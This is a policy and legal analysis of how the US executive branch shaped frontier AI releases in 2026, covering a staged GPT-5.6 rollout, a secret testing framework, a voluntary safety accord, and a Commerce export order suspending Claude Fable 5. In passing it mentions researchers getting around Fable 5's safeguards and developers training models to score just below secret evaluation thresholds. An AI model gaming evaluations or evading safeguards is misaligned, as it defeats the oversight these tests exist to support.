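OpenAI showed the administration its plans for GPT-5.6 shortly before launching the model on 26 June. Officials, who had not yet finished the voluntary testing framework, asked it to begin with a limited group. About 20 partners got access, according to Quartz. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had shared names with the government and received feedback, and that the government had approved the first users. Officials could therefore apparently object to particular customers.

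The request changed OpenAI's release plans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the request "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives a second reason for releasing the model in phases: tests cannot capture every way people might misuse it. But OpenAI had concluded that the model fell short of "Critical", a cyber capability threshold in its own safety policy. In tests on the code behind two web browsers, the model found bugs but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. Altman's post suggests that without the request OpenAI would have launched widely that day.

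OpenAI described its agreement as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic. It said a limited preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That reason is odd if the choice was free, because a company that could launch widely in June would need a path to a July launch only if it expected trouble from going ahead alone. OpenAI may also have wanted goodwill, since it was helping the administration design the framework at the time. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, twelve days after the preview began.

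The order does not provide for this sequence. Trump had told officials to design a way for developers to offer the government early access, but in the GPT-5.6 case, officials influenced who else could have the model and how long the public had to wait.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was taking over the choice of early users through a programme called Gold Eagle. Until then, Anthropic had decided through its Project Glasswing who could use Mythos, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. Accounts of the CNBC report differ on how much had already changed. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that the government was already dictating access. Quartz (2026) wrote that the programme would create a central body, and that companies would need its approval before bringing partners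 into a launch.

The White House answered that participation was "voluntary". This does not quite contradict CNBC's anonymous sources, because a developer could be free to stay out of a programme but have to accept the government's choice of partners if it joins.

The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework. The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to it at the White House, according to Fortune (2026). Officials did not publish the framework, and *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that they had not disclosed the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. Smaller developers that were not at the meeting could not find out which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

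The framework was still secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and no news outlet appears to have reported its publication since. The questions Conner lists as unanswered include whether a participating developer may still share its models with foreign governments.

Secrecy is defensible for the test questions and perhaps the pass mark. A published threshold would tell adversaries which hacking abilities worry the NSA, and developers could train models to score just below it. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder, raised the risk that companies would "game" benchmarks. These concerns do not explain why officials should hide how long a review takes, who makes the decision, or how a company can ask them to reconsider. The agencies can publish guidance on closely related matters. In the autumn,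 the Commerce centre, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported.

Secrecy also increases officials' effective control. A developer that does not know the rules cannot show that it has followed them, and its rivals cannot tell whether officials treated all developers equally. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that in June the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

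### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The one-page accord commits the companies to four layers of control over their frontier models, from internal monitoring to board oversight. On 3 December administration officials and the companies set dates for each layer, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

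| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) | Announce a process for introducing the controls | 31 December 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
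| Independent committee of the board | "Aim to" meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The accord covers safety but not release decisions. No layer requires a company to delay a model, even if the auditor finds a serious fault. The internal team and the auditor report to the board committee, not to the government, and the committee is supposed to make sure that the company fixes any problems. The companies choose their own auditors, and Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord sets no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore hire auditors who examine different things and both meet the December deadline.

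Outside audits could still improve safety. A developer is often the main judge of its own safety tests, and an outside evaluator with access to its systems might catch problems its staff missed or did not want to find. The benefit depends largely on how much access the auditors get, which the December dates do not determine.

#### If a company breaks its promise

Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it has no other direct force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it imposes no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and creates no certification system. A company without an auditor on 1 January 2027 will owe no fine, and no official will gain the right to stop its next release.

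The indirect consequences are harder to predict. To treat a broken promise as deception, the FTC would need a fairly definite claim that had misled people about something they cared about. The absence of a promised auditor would be easier to prove than a failure to "aim to" hold a meeting.

A broken promise might also help someone who sues a developer after an accident. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. If most frontier developers hire outside auditors, a court may ask why the defendant did not. This would take years and would affect how much a company pays for an accident more than whether it may release a model.

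Officials could also retaliate with an unrelated power. Emil Michael, another vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has said that the administration would probably reimpose export controls on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. By Cato's account, he did not define cooperation, but a company that ignores its promises under the accord could easily be judged uncooperative under any definition he chose.

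### Is this licensing in practice?

Critics with very different politics have called the arrangement a licensing system. Adam Conner, writing for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step created such a system, but argues that the steps together amount to one. Besides the example made of Anthropic, he points to the administration's influence over what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to a president having this power without rules. In his hypothetical example, officials secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats.

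Cato objects to jawboning, in which officials informally pressure private companies to do what the officials could not order. A normal regulator has to apply criteria, give reasons and face appeals. Cato argues that the executive can now take a model off the market without doing any of this, and that a future president could do the same to a company whose models he considers politically biased. Cato goes too far when it claims that a company therefore cannot turn to the courts. Anthropic has been fighting the supply-chain designation in federal court, although secrecy makes such cases harder to win.

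The administration responds that the framework is voluntary, as the order provides. Trump has repeatedly rejected broad AI legislation and prefers what he calls "tremendous self-policing". Officials can point out that OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, and that the restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks. Governments often make requests of companies, and agreeing to a request because it seems sensible is different from applying for a licence.

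A licensing system normally includes a duty to get permission, criteria for granting it, an official who has to decide, and a penalty for going ahead without it. In the GPT-5.6 case, officials made a decision and OpenAI waited for it, although it had no legal duty to wait and nobody has published any criteria. The penalty for refusing was uncertain but a real possibility, since Anthropic's models had just disappeared from the market. "Licensing" therefore describes the effect on OpenAI quite well, but it makes the arrangement sound more rule-bound than it was. A licence applicant can usually insist on an answer, whereas here officials could choose whether to step in, which is closer to a veto they may use at any time.

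There is little evidence that this veto has become a system, mainly one order, one request and an anonymously sourced report about partner lists. OpenAI's compliance does not show whether it agreed with officials or feared them, because a company would wait for approval in either case. If a developer released a covered frontier model over officials' objections and faced no consequences, the claim that the framework is voluntary would be much more convincing. Michael's remark suggests that the developer would face consequences, and developers have probably noticed that remark.

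### When a request becomes coercion

The Supreme Court has long distinguished between officials who persuade and officials who coerce. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or punish anyone, but in its notices it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers also visited distributors to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. Rhode Island argued that he had chosen to follow advice, but the Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship because people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

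*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who headed New York's insurance regulator. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that she had offered to be lenient about breaches of insurance law by Lloyd's, the insurance market, if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these facts, if true, would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vullo could criticise the NRA as harshly as she liked and urge companies to drop it, but she could not use her power over those companies to punish or suppress the NRA's speech.

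Courts applying *Vullo* ask whether a reasonable person, looking at the whole context, would understand the official to be threatening adverse government action. They consider four factors, none of which decides the case alone: the official's words and tone, whether she has regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether she referred to adverse consequences.

These factors conflict in the case of GPT-5.6. The administration had shown two weeks earlier that it could take a model off the market, which counts heavily towards coercion. But OpenAI publicly said that it had received a request and responded voluntarily, and nobody has reported that officials mentioned any consequences of refusing. Michael later linked a specific sanction to a failure to cooperate, so a developer that received a similar request now would have a stronger case that it was coerced than OpenAI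 had in June.

A company would still have to show that the pressure was aimed at speech. Both precedents involve officials who wanted to suppress particular publications or views. An official who restricts a model because it can break into computer networks has a different purpose, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. The precedents would fit much better if officials demanded changes to a model's political answers as a condition of its release. Where speech is not involved, a company would usually have to argue that an agency had in effect issued an order that no statute allowed, or had skipped the procedure for issuing one.

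The people who lose access to a model might sue even if its developer does not. In *Bantam Books*, the publishers sued rather than the distributor who received the notices, and in *Vullo*, the NRA sued rather than the insurers. But such plaintiffs have to prove that the government caused their loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users failed to stop federal officials from pressing platforms to remove posts, because they had not shown that this pressure, rather than the platforms' own judgement, was likely to harm them in future. A customer left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would face the same difficulty, since OpenAI might have wanted a small preview anyway.

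A developer that wins on the law may also get little relief. After the Supreme Court's decision, a federal appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Officials who press AI developers today could make the same argument, and theirs would be stronger because no court has yet applied these precedents to the release of an AI model.

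## Acting without Congress: the export order against Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to the model without a licence. OpenAI could say it had agreed to delay GPT-5.6, but Anthropic had no such choice. Congress had never voted for such a restriction. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018, before companies sold the public access to general-purpose AI models.

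### How a president uses an old statute

A president who wants to act without a new law usually looks for an existing one that gives him or one of his departments enough power. If Congress wrote that law broadly, officials can apply it to something no legislator had in mind.

Courts still judge such actions by a test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, Truman told his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against the seizure by six votes to three. Jackson, who was in the majority, wrote separately that a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the matter:

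- If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is greatest, because he has Congress's powers as well as his own.
- If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, he has only his own constitutional powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.
- If the action conflicts with what Congress has said or implied, the president's power is at its lowest. He can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress may not restrict.

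Jackson thought the steel seizure conflicted with the will of Congress. Existing statutes, including the Defense Production Act, let the president take property under certain conditions, and the government admitted it had not met them. When a statute allows an action only under conditions the president hasn't met, he can therefore be in a weaker legal position than if there were no statute, because the conditions show what Congress did not want him to do.

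Commerce claimed that Congress had authorised its order to Anthropic. If the export statute covers what the department did, the order had a strong legal basis. If officials ignored conditions that Congress had attached, the order looks more like Truman's steel seizure. Trump could still argue that his own powers over defence and foreign affairs authorised the order, but Truman made a similar argument during a war and lost.

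### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

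The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said officials had asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that it had refused. Anthropic considered the problem minor and wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

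At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Until further notice, the company would need an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the US, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own researchers. NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

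Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that night. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

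Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models. According to DW, which cites a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to both DW and *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

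| Dates in 2026 | Whom Anthropic could serve without a licence | Which customers had access |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Anyone, as far as Anthropic had been told | Fable 5: the general public. Mythos 5: selected partners |
| 12 to 26 June | US persons only | None |
| 26 to 30 June | US persons. For Mythos 5, also foreign employees of listed organisations | Fable 5: none. Mythos 5: listed organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
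| From 1 July | Anyone | Fable 5: the general public. Mythos 5: a set of US organisations |

Throughout these weeks, American citizens could legally have used Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to offer it to them. American organisations likewise did not need a licence for their American staff, so the 26 June list formally helped only their foreign employees. In practice, it became a list of approved domestic customers. After 30 June, when the licence requirement no longer existed, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5.

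### The legal theory

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, requires the commerce secretary to control exports of certain "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", which describes an is-informed letter well.

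However, the U.S. Code applies this power only to technology that the government has already identified through a process involving several departments. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether the controls would limit its spread. The process must also include a public comment period.

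Commerce could not have held a comment period on Fable 5 in the three days between its release and the letter. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process. Commerce's best answer is probably that it does not have to identify every product separately. In 2018, BIS, its export-control bureau, had asked for public comments on 14 categories of emerging technology, including AI. But asking whether some AI technology needs controls is different from deciding that it does. If Commerce skipped that decision, it used the quick procedure Congress allowed without first completing the slower one Congress required.

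The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, does not require public comment. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an "unacceptable risk" that the item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines such use fairly narrowly. The item has to help develop, produce, operate or maintain listed kinds of military equipment, or become part of it, in support of a military intelligence organisation.

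Commerce's letter applied to a Canadian accountant as much as to a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the reported hacking abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 give the fear of diversion some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using this regulation against every foreign person in the world. Commerce could reply that Anthropic had no way to tell the accountant from an intelligence officer using an account in Canada. That would be a reasonable argument for a ban of a few weeks while the company improved its checks, but a weak one for a permanent ban.

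BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply, but Anthropic had a better chance of restoring its service by negotiating for the letter's withdrawal. In that negotiation, officials could ask for things that are not part of a licence application.

The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer in California who shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague may need the same licence as one who emails them to India. Without this rule, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign nationals in the United States, and its foreign researchers there could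 have kept using the models.

### Is using a model an export?

When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls. She receives an answer, but not the model's weights or anything else that would let her run it herself. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability, not possession of a technology.

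BIS had long taken much the same view. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown says companies have widely relied on, the bureau treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the provider did not transfer technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay cites as further support a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The essay also notes that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

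In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take this as a sign that current law does not cover such use. The bill is only modest evidence of that, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about existing law, and one chamber cannot change the law by itself.

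The government's best reply is that the model's answers may themselves be controlled exports. Export law treats information as technology if someone needs it to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model writes software for a cyberattack, Rozenshtein suggests, its answer might be controlled technology, and the answer does cross the border. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who asks an American model for missile guidance code. It would not matter that the weights stayed in the United States, just as staying in Boston would not excuse a consultant who emails missile designs to a foreign client.

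This reply supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. Most of Fable 5's answers contained nothing that export law controls. To justify a ban on all use by foreigners, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers and that the whole service therefore had to stop until they improved. The legal dispute would then depend heavily on how well the safeguards worked, and Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, then called CAISI, agreed that both its old and its new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The letter also named the models but did not say which controlled items their answers might help someone build or use.

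Another possible reply is that customers can extract some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. They can do this through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and using the answers to train a competing model. Anthropic has accused foreign developers of doing this. But distillation takes a great deal of work, and BIS does not treat object code as released source code merely because an engineer could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

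Fable 5's public availability causes another problem for Commerce, because export regulations generally do not cover software that its maker has already distributed widely. If giving customers access counts as releasing the model, this exception might apply, since Anthropic gave the public access on 9 June. If access does not count as a release, ordinary customers were not receiving an export of the model. Commerce could answer that customers received only limited use of Fable 5, not a copy, but it would then concede most of the original objection. The argument about individual answers avoids this difficulty.

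Some lawyers are more sympathetic to the government's position. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and exist to govern capabilities like frontier models. This is a persuasive account of the controls' purpose, but the regulations define what counts as an export in some detail, and under the rules in force in June, the objection to the order seems stronger than this defense.

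### What the order could not do

#### Stop a release to Americans

Export controls apply only when a technology crosses a border or reaches a foreign person. If a developer offers a frontier model only to US citizens and permanent residents, and keeps the weights in the United States, the Commerce Department has no export to license. According to a newsletter from the Council on Foreign Relations, the June order allowed Americans access in theory but was close to a blanket ban in practice. The order had that effect because Anthropic lacked identity checks like those banks use. With them, it might have kept Fable 5 running for American customers.

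Even with such a release, the developer would lose its foreign customers, and American companies would have to keep the model from any employee who was a foreign person. The developer's own foreign researchers could not use it either. Rozenshtein warns that this might exclude some of the people best able to fix the problem that worried the government. A developer with a legal right to serve Americans might therefore negotiate anyway.

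The order did nothing about comparable foreign models. Anthropic says that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could do everything shown in the Amazon report. An American export rule cannot take a Chinese company's model off the market in China. If Anthropic's tests are right, a foreign attacker who lost access to Claude Fable 5 could still get this help from other models, such as Kimi K2.7.

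#### Require particular safety tests

Lutnick could demand that Anthropic get a licence, but the two provisions he cited do not list tests that an AI model must pass. BIS can attach conditions to licences, so it might have tried to introduce tests that way. No source reports that Anthropic received a licence, and the safety measures came from the negotiations.

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, an automated filter that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and CAISI tested it. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic then announced four commitments that went beyond the terms in Lutnick's letter. It would give government evaluators early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards.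 It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious ways around the safeguards, to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

Romer and Rosenthal's model of budget referendums helps explain why the government got so much. A proposer can ask for more when the fallback is worse for the person who has to agree. On 12 June, Anthropic's fallback changed from selling both models to selling neither, so even demanding terms were an improvement.

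These terms are still a poor substitute for a testing requirement. They do not specify the tests, a passing score or how long a review may take. If Anthropic breaks the terms, Commerce's stated remedy is to bring back the export controls, which have the same legal weaknesses as before. Anthropic may have wanted to do some of this anyway. It had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and its 12 June statement supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process.

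#### Set a general rule

The letter bound only Anthropic. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Competitors could not tell whether Commerce objected to a certain level of capability, a certain kind of flaw in the safeguards, or Anthropic's behaviour when officials complained. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

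BIS has often used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually name particular customers and often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The essay warns that Commerce may be limited to one-off private directives unless the government considers broader safety regulation.

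That is probably too pessimistic about the export powers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria for models of concern and place them in a temporary category of its control list, so every developer would know which models needed a licence. The bureau can also act quickly. On 15 November 2026 it issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips. The rule took effect four days later, before the public comment period ended.

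The chip rule suggests that BIS now interprets its powers more broadly. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the rule as a claim by BIS to authority over the service of providing computing power, contrary to the bureau's earlier advice on cloud computing. The rule is an imperfect precedent for AI models, however, because it governs what companies do with chips that have already been exported, whereas Fable 5's weights do not leave the United States when a customer in Malaysia asks it a question.

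In the same rule, BIS formally rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights of the most advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. BIS had announced the rescission in May 2025, but until the new rule it had only a policy of not enforcing the old one. The department therefore removed a general export control written for frontier models five months after restricting two of them by letter. That control would not have reached ordinary users of Fable 5, who never receive its weights, but developers could at least tell in advance what it covered.

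### Other statutes a president could use

The president has two other obvious statutes to draw on, the Defense Production Act of 1950 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Both give him wide powers over private companies, but Congress did not write either one for deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell.

| Statute | What it authorises most clearly | What would be a stretch |
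|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Requiring licences to send sensitive technology abroad or release it to foreign nationals | Treating all foreign use of an online model as an export |
| Defense Production Act | Putting defence orders first and collecting information from industry | Banning a release or requiring approval for it |
| IEEPA | Blocking dealings with foreign adversaries in a declared emergency | Cutting off every foreign user, or stopping sales between Americans |

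Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require a company to accept and fill contracts for national defence before its other orders. A developer short of computing power could have to serve the Pentagon before its commercial customers. The act also lets the president collect information from industry, and Biden used this power for his reporting rule. Some critics thought even that rule stretched a law about wartime supply.

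Blocking a release would stretch the act much further. The act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and a government lawyer might argue that this includes deciding who gets a frontier model. But the president may not use it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds, among other things, that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. Fable 5 would probably not count as scarce, since officials worried that it was too easily available. Computing power is scarce, so the president would have a better case for directing a developer's data centres to defence work. That might delay a release as a side effect, but it would not make the model safer.

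IEEPA is better suited to restricting foreign access. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. He can then regulate or prohibit many transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury has already used these powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, so the government would not have to prove that using a model is an export. An order barring American developers from serving named Chinese military companies would be a fairly conventional use of the law.

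A ban on every foreign user would be much harder to defend, because a threat from China does not obviously justify cutting off Canadians. IEEPA also protects "informational materials", such as publications and films. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, argued in its June lawsuit that Fable 5 and its answers count as informational materials, though no court has decided the point. The Harvard essay counts this protection as a disadvantage of IEEPA compared with the export regulations. But Commerce had the same problem with § 4817, one of its two legal grounds, because the commerce secretary cannot use that section against anything the IEEPA exceptions cover.

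The Supreme Court has also become less willing to let presidents claim large new powers under IEEPA. In February 2026 it held that the act does not authorise tariffs, although the text lets the president "regulate" imports. A president who used the act to create a licensing system for AI models would risk a similar ruling.

None of the three statutes clearly lets a president stop an American developer from releasing a dangerous model to American customers. A president could combine them, for example by demanding information under one and restricting foreign sales under another. This would give officials a good deal of influence over a company that sells worldwide, but not the power to block a domestic release.

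### Acting first and binding developers

The June order supports the view that the executive can act before Congress and the courts. Commerce got Fable 5 off the market three days after its release, without a vote or a hearing. But officials had a chance to object before release. According to Anthropic, the government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and officials intervened only after hearing of Amazon's findings.

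The order gives weaker support to the premise that executive action binds developers. It imposed a legal duty on Anthropic, backed by penalties, to keep foreign nationals away from the models. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped its case once access returned, so nobody knows whether that duty would have survived in court.

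The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but they lost Fable 5 because the company could not separate them from everyone else quickly enough. Commerce could probably cause the same result at another developer that has customers around the world and no way to check their nationality. It would have much more trouble doing so with a developer that verified its users' identities, sold mainly to Americans and employed few foreign researchers.

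## Who decides within the executive branch

In 2026, Howard Lutnick at Commerce, the NSA's director and several White House officials had some power over frontier AI models, and they did not always agree about who should be in charge. Most theoretical models of unilateral action leave out such disagreements because they treat the executive as one person with one policy view.

Treating executive branch officials as one actor does little harm if the president can make all of them do what he wants. If he cannot, officials may impose a decision on a developer that the president never made, or fail to impose one that he wanted.

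### Theories of presidential control

The Constitution vests "the executive Power" in a single president. According to the unitary executive theory, anyone else who carries out federal law therefore acts for him, and he must be able to control them, at least by dismissing them. Opponents reply that the Constitution also lets Congress create offices and decide how they work, and they argue that this includes protecting some officials from dismissal.

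A stronger version of the theory holds that the president may personally make any decision that a statute assigns to one of his officials. The law professor Peter Strauss rejected this in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* (2007). He argued that when Congress gives a decision to a particular official, the president may supervise her, press her and dismiss her, but the decision is still hers. In 1833, Andrew Jackson wanted to move federal deposits out of the Bank of the United States, but the law gave that decision to the Treasury secretary, William Duane, who refused. Jackson dismissed him and appointed Roger Taney, who did as Jackson wished.

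The same question could arise over a frontier model, because Congress gave the commerce secretary one of the export powers used against Anthropic. On Strauss's view, if Lutnick had refused to sign the June letter, Trump could have replaced him but could not have signed it himself. Under either theory, a president willing to dismiss officials will usually get his way, though he may lose some days and attract unwanted attention.

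Elena Kagan, who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House and later joined the Supreme Court, took a middle position in *Presidential Administration* (2001). She based presidential control on what Congress probably intended. When a statute gives a power to a department head, who already answers to the president, she would assume that Congress meant to let the president direct its use unless the statute indicates otherwise. Congress could still keep a decision from the president by giving it to an independent commission.

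Kagan also described how presidents exercise this control through formal directives to agencies. By her count, Clinton issued 107 about domestic regulation, compared with nine from Ronald Reagan and four from George H. W. Bush. Clinton then presented the results to the public as his own policy. Kagan approved, partly because voters could see whom to praise or blame. That defence is weaker for much of what happened to frontier developers in 2026, because officials made private requests and sent a confidential letter, and voters cannot hold a president responsible for instructions they never hear about.

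Andrew Rudalevige's *By Executive Order* (2021) casts doubt on how much presidents decide even when they sign an order. He traced more than 500 executive orders from the 1930s onwards through archives, and more than 200 drafts that were never issued. Agencies had proposed most of the orders. Drafts then usually went to other departments for comment, and the Justice Department checked their legality. Rudalevige concludes that presidents have to bargain with their own officials over directives that look unilateral.

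The archives show that presidents often choose among options that other people have written for them. But his figures do not show that agencies usually got what they wanted, because an agency that hopes for a signature will propose something the president is likely to accept, much as a president avoids orders that Congress would overturn.

### How presidents direct agencies and how agencies respond

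The president appoints the head of each department with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them without it. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's own staff, reviews each department's spending request before Congress sees it. The president can also create a new body in the White House and assign existing officials to it, but normally needs a statute to merge or abolish departments. The last general law that made such mergers and abolitions easier expired in 1984.

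These powers work better for stopping an activity than for starting one. A president can dismiss the head of a testing programme in an afternoon, but creating a good programme takes longer because it needs specialists whom the AI companies also want to hire and money that only Congress can appropriate.

Officials who disagree with the president seldom refuse an instruction outright. They usually know more about the subject than he does, and few presidents could judge for themselves whether a model can break into a bank's network. Whoever writes the first draft of an order also chooses the numbers and definitions that everyone else argues about.

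Officials can also resist by delaying, especially on a matter the president is not following closely. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a draft order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers circulated inside the administration and then stalled. An industry uses such a body to set and enforce rules for its own members. Drafts like this one are easy to miss when counting presidential actions.

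Officials are in a stronger position when a statute requires their work. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* required the defense secretary to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026 and listed the senior officers who had to sit on it. Neither the secretary nor the president may lawfully skip that duty because he considers the committee a waste of time. The statute protects the work from the White House, but it does not guarantee that the work will be done well.

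### The order Trump did not sign in May

On 21 May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an AI order hours before the ceremony, when some of the executives he had invited were already on their way to Washington. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

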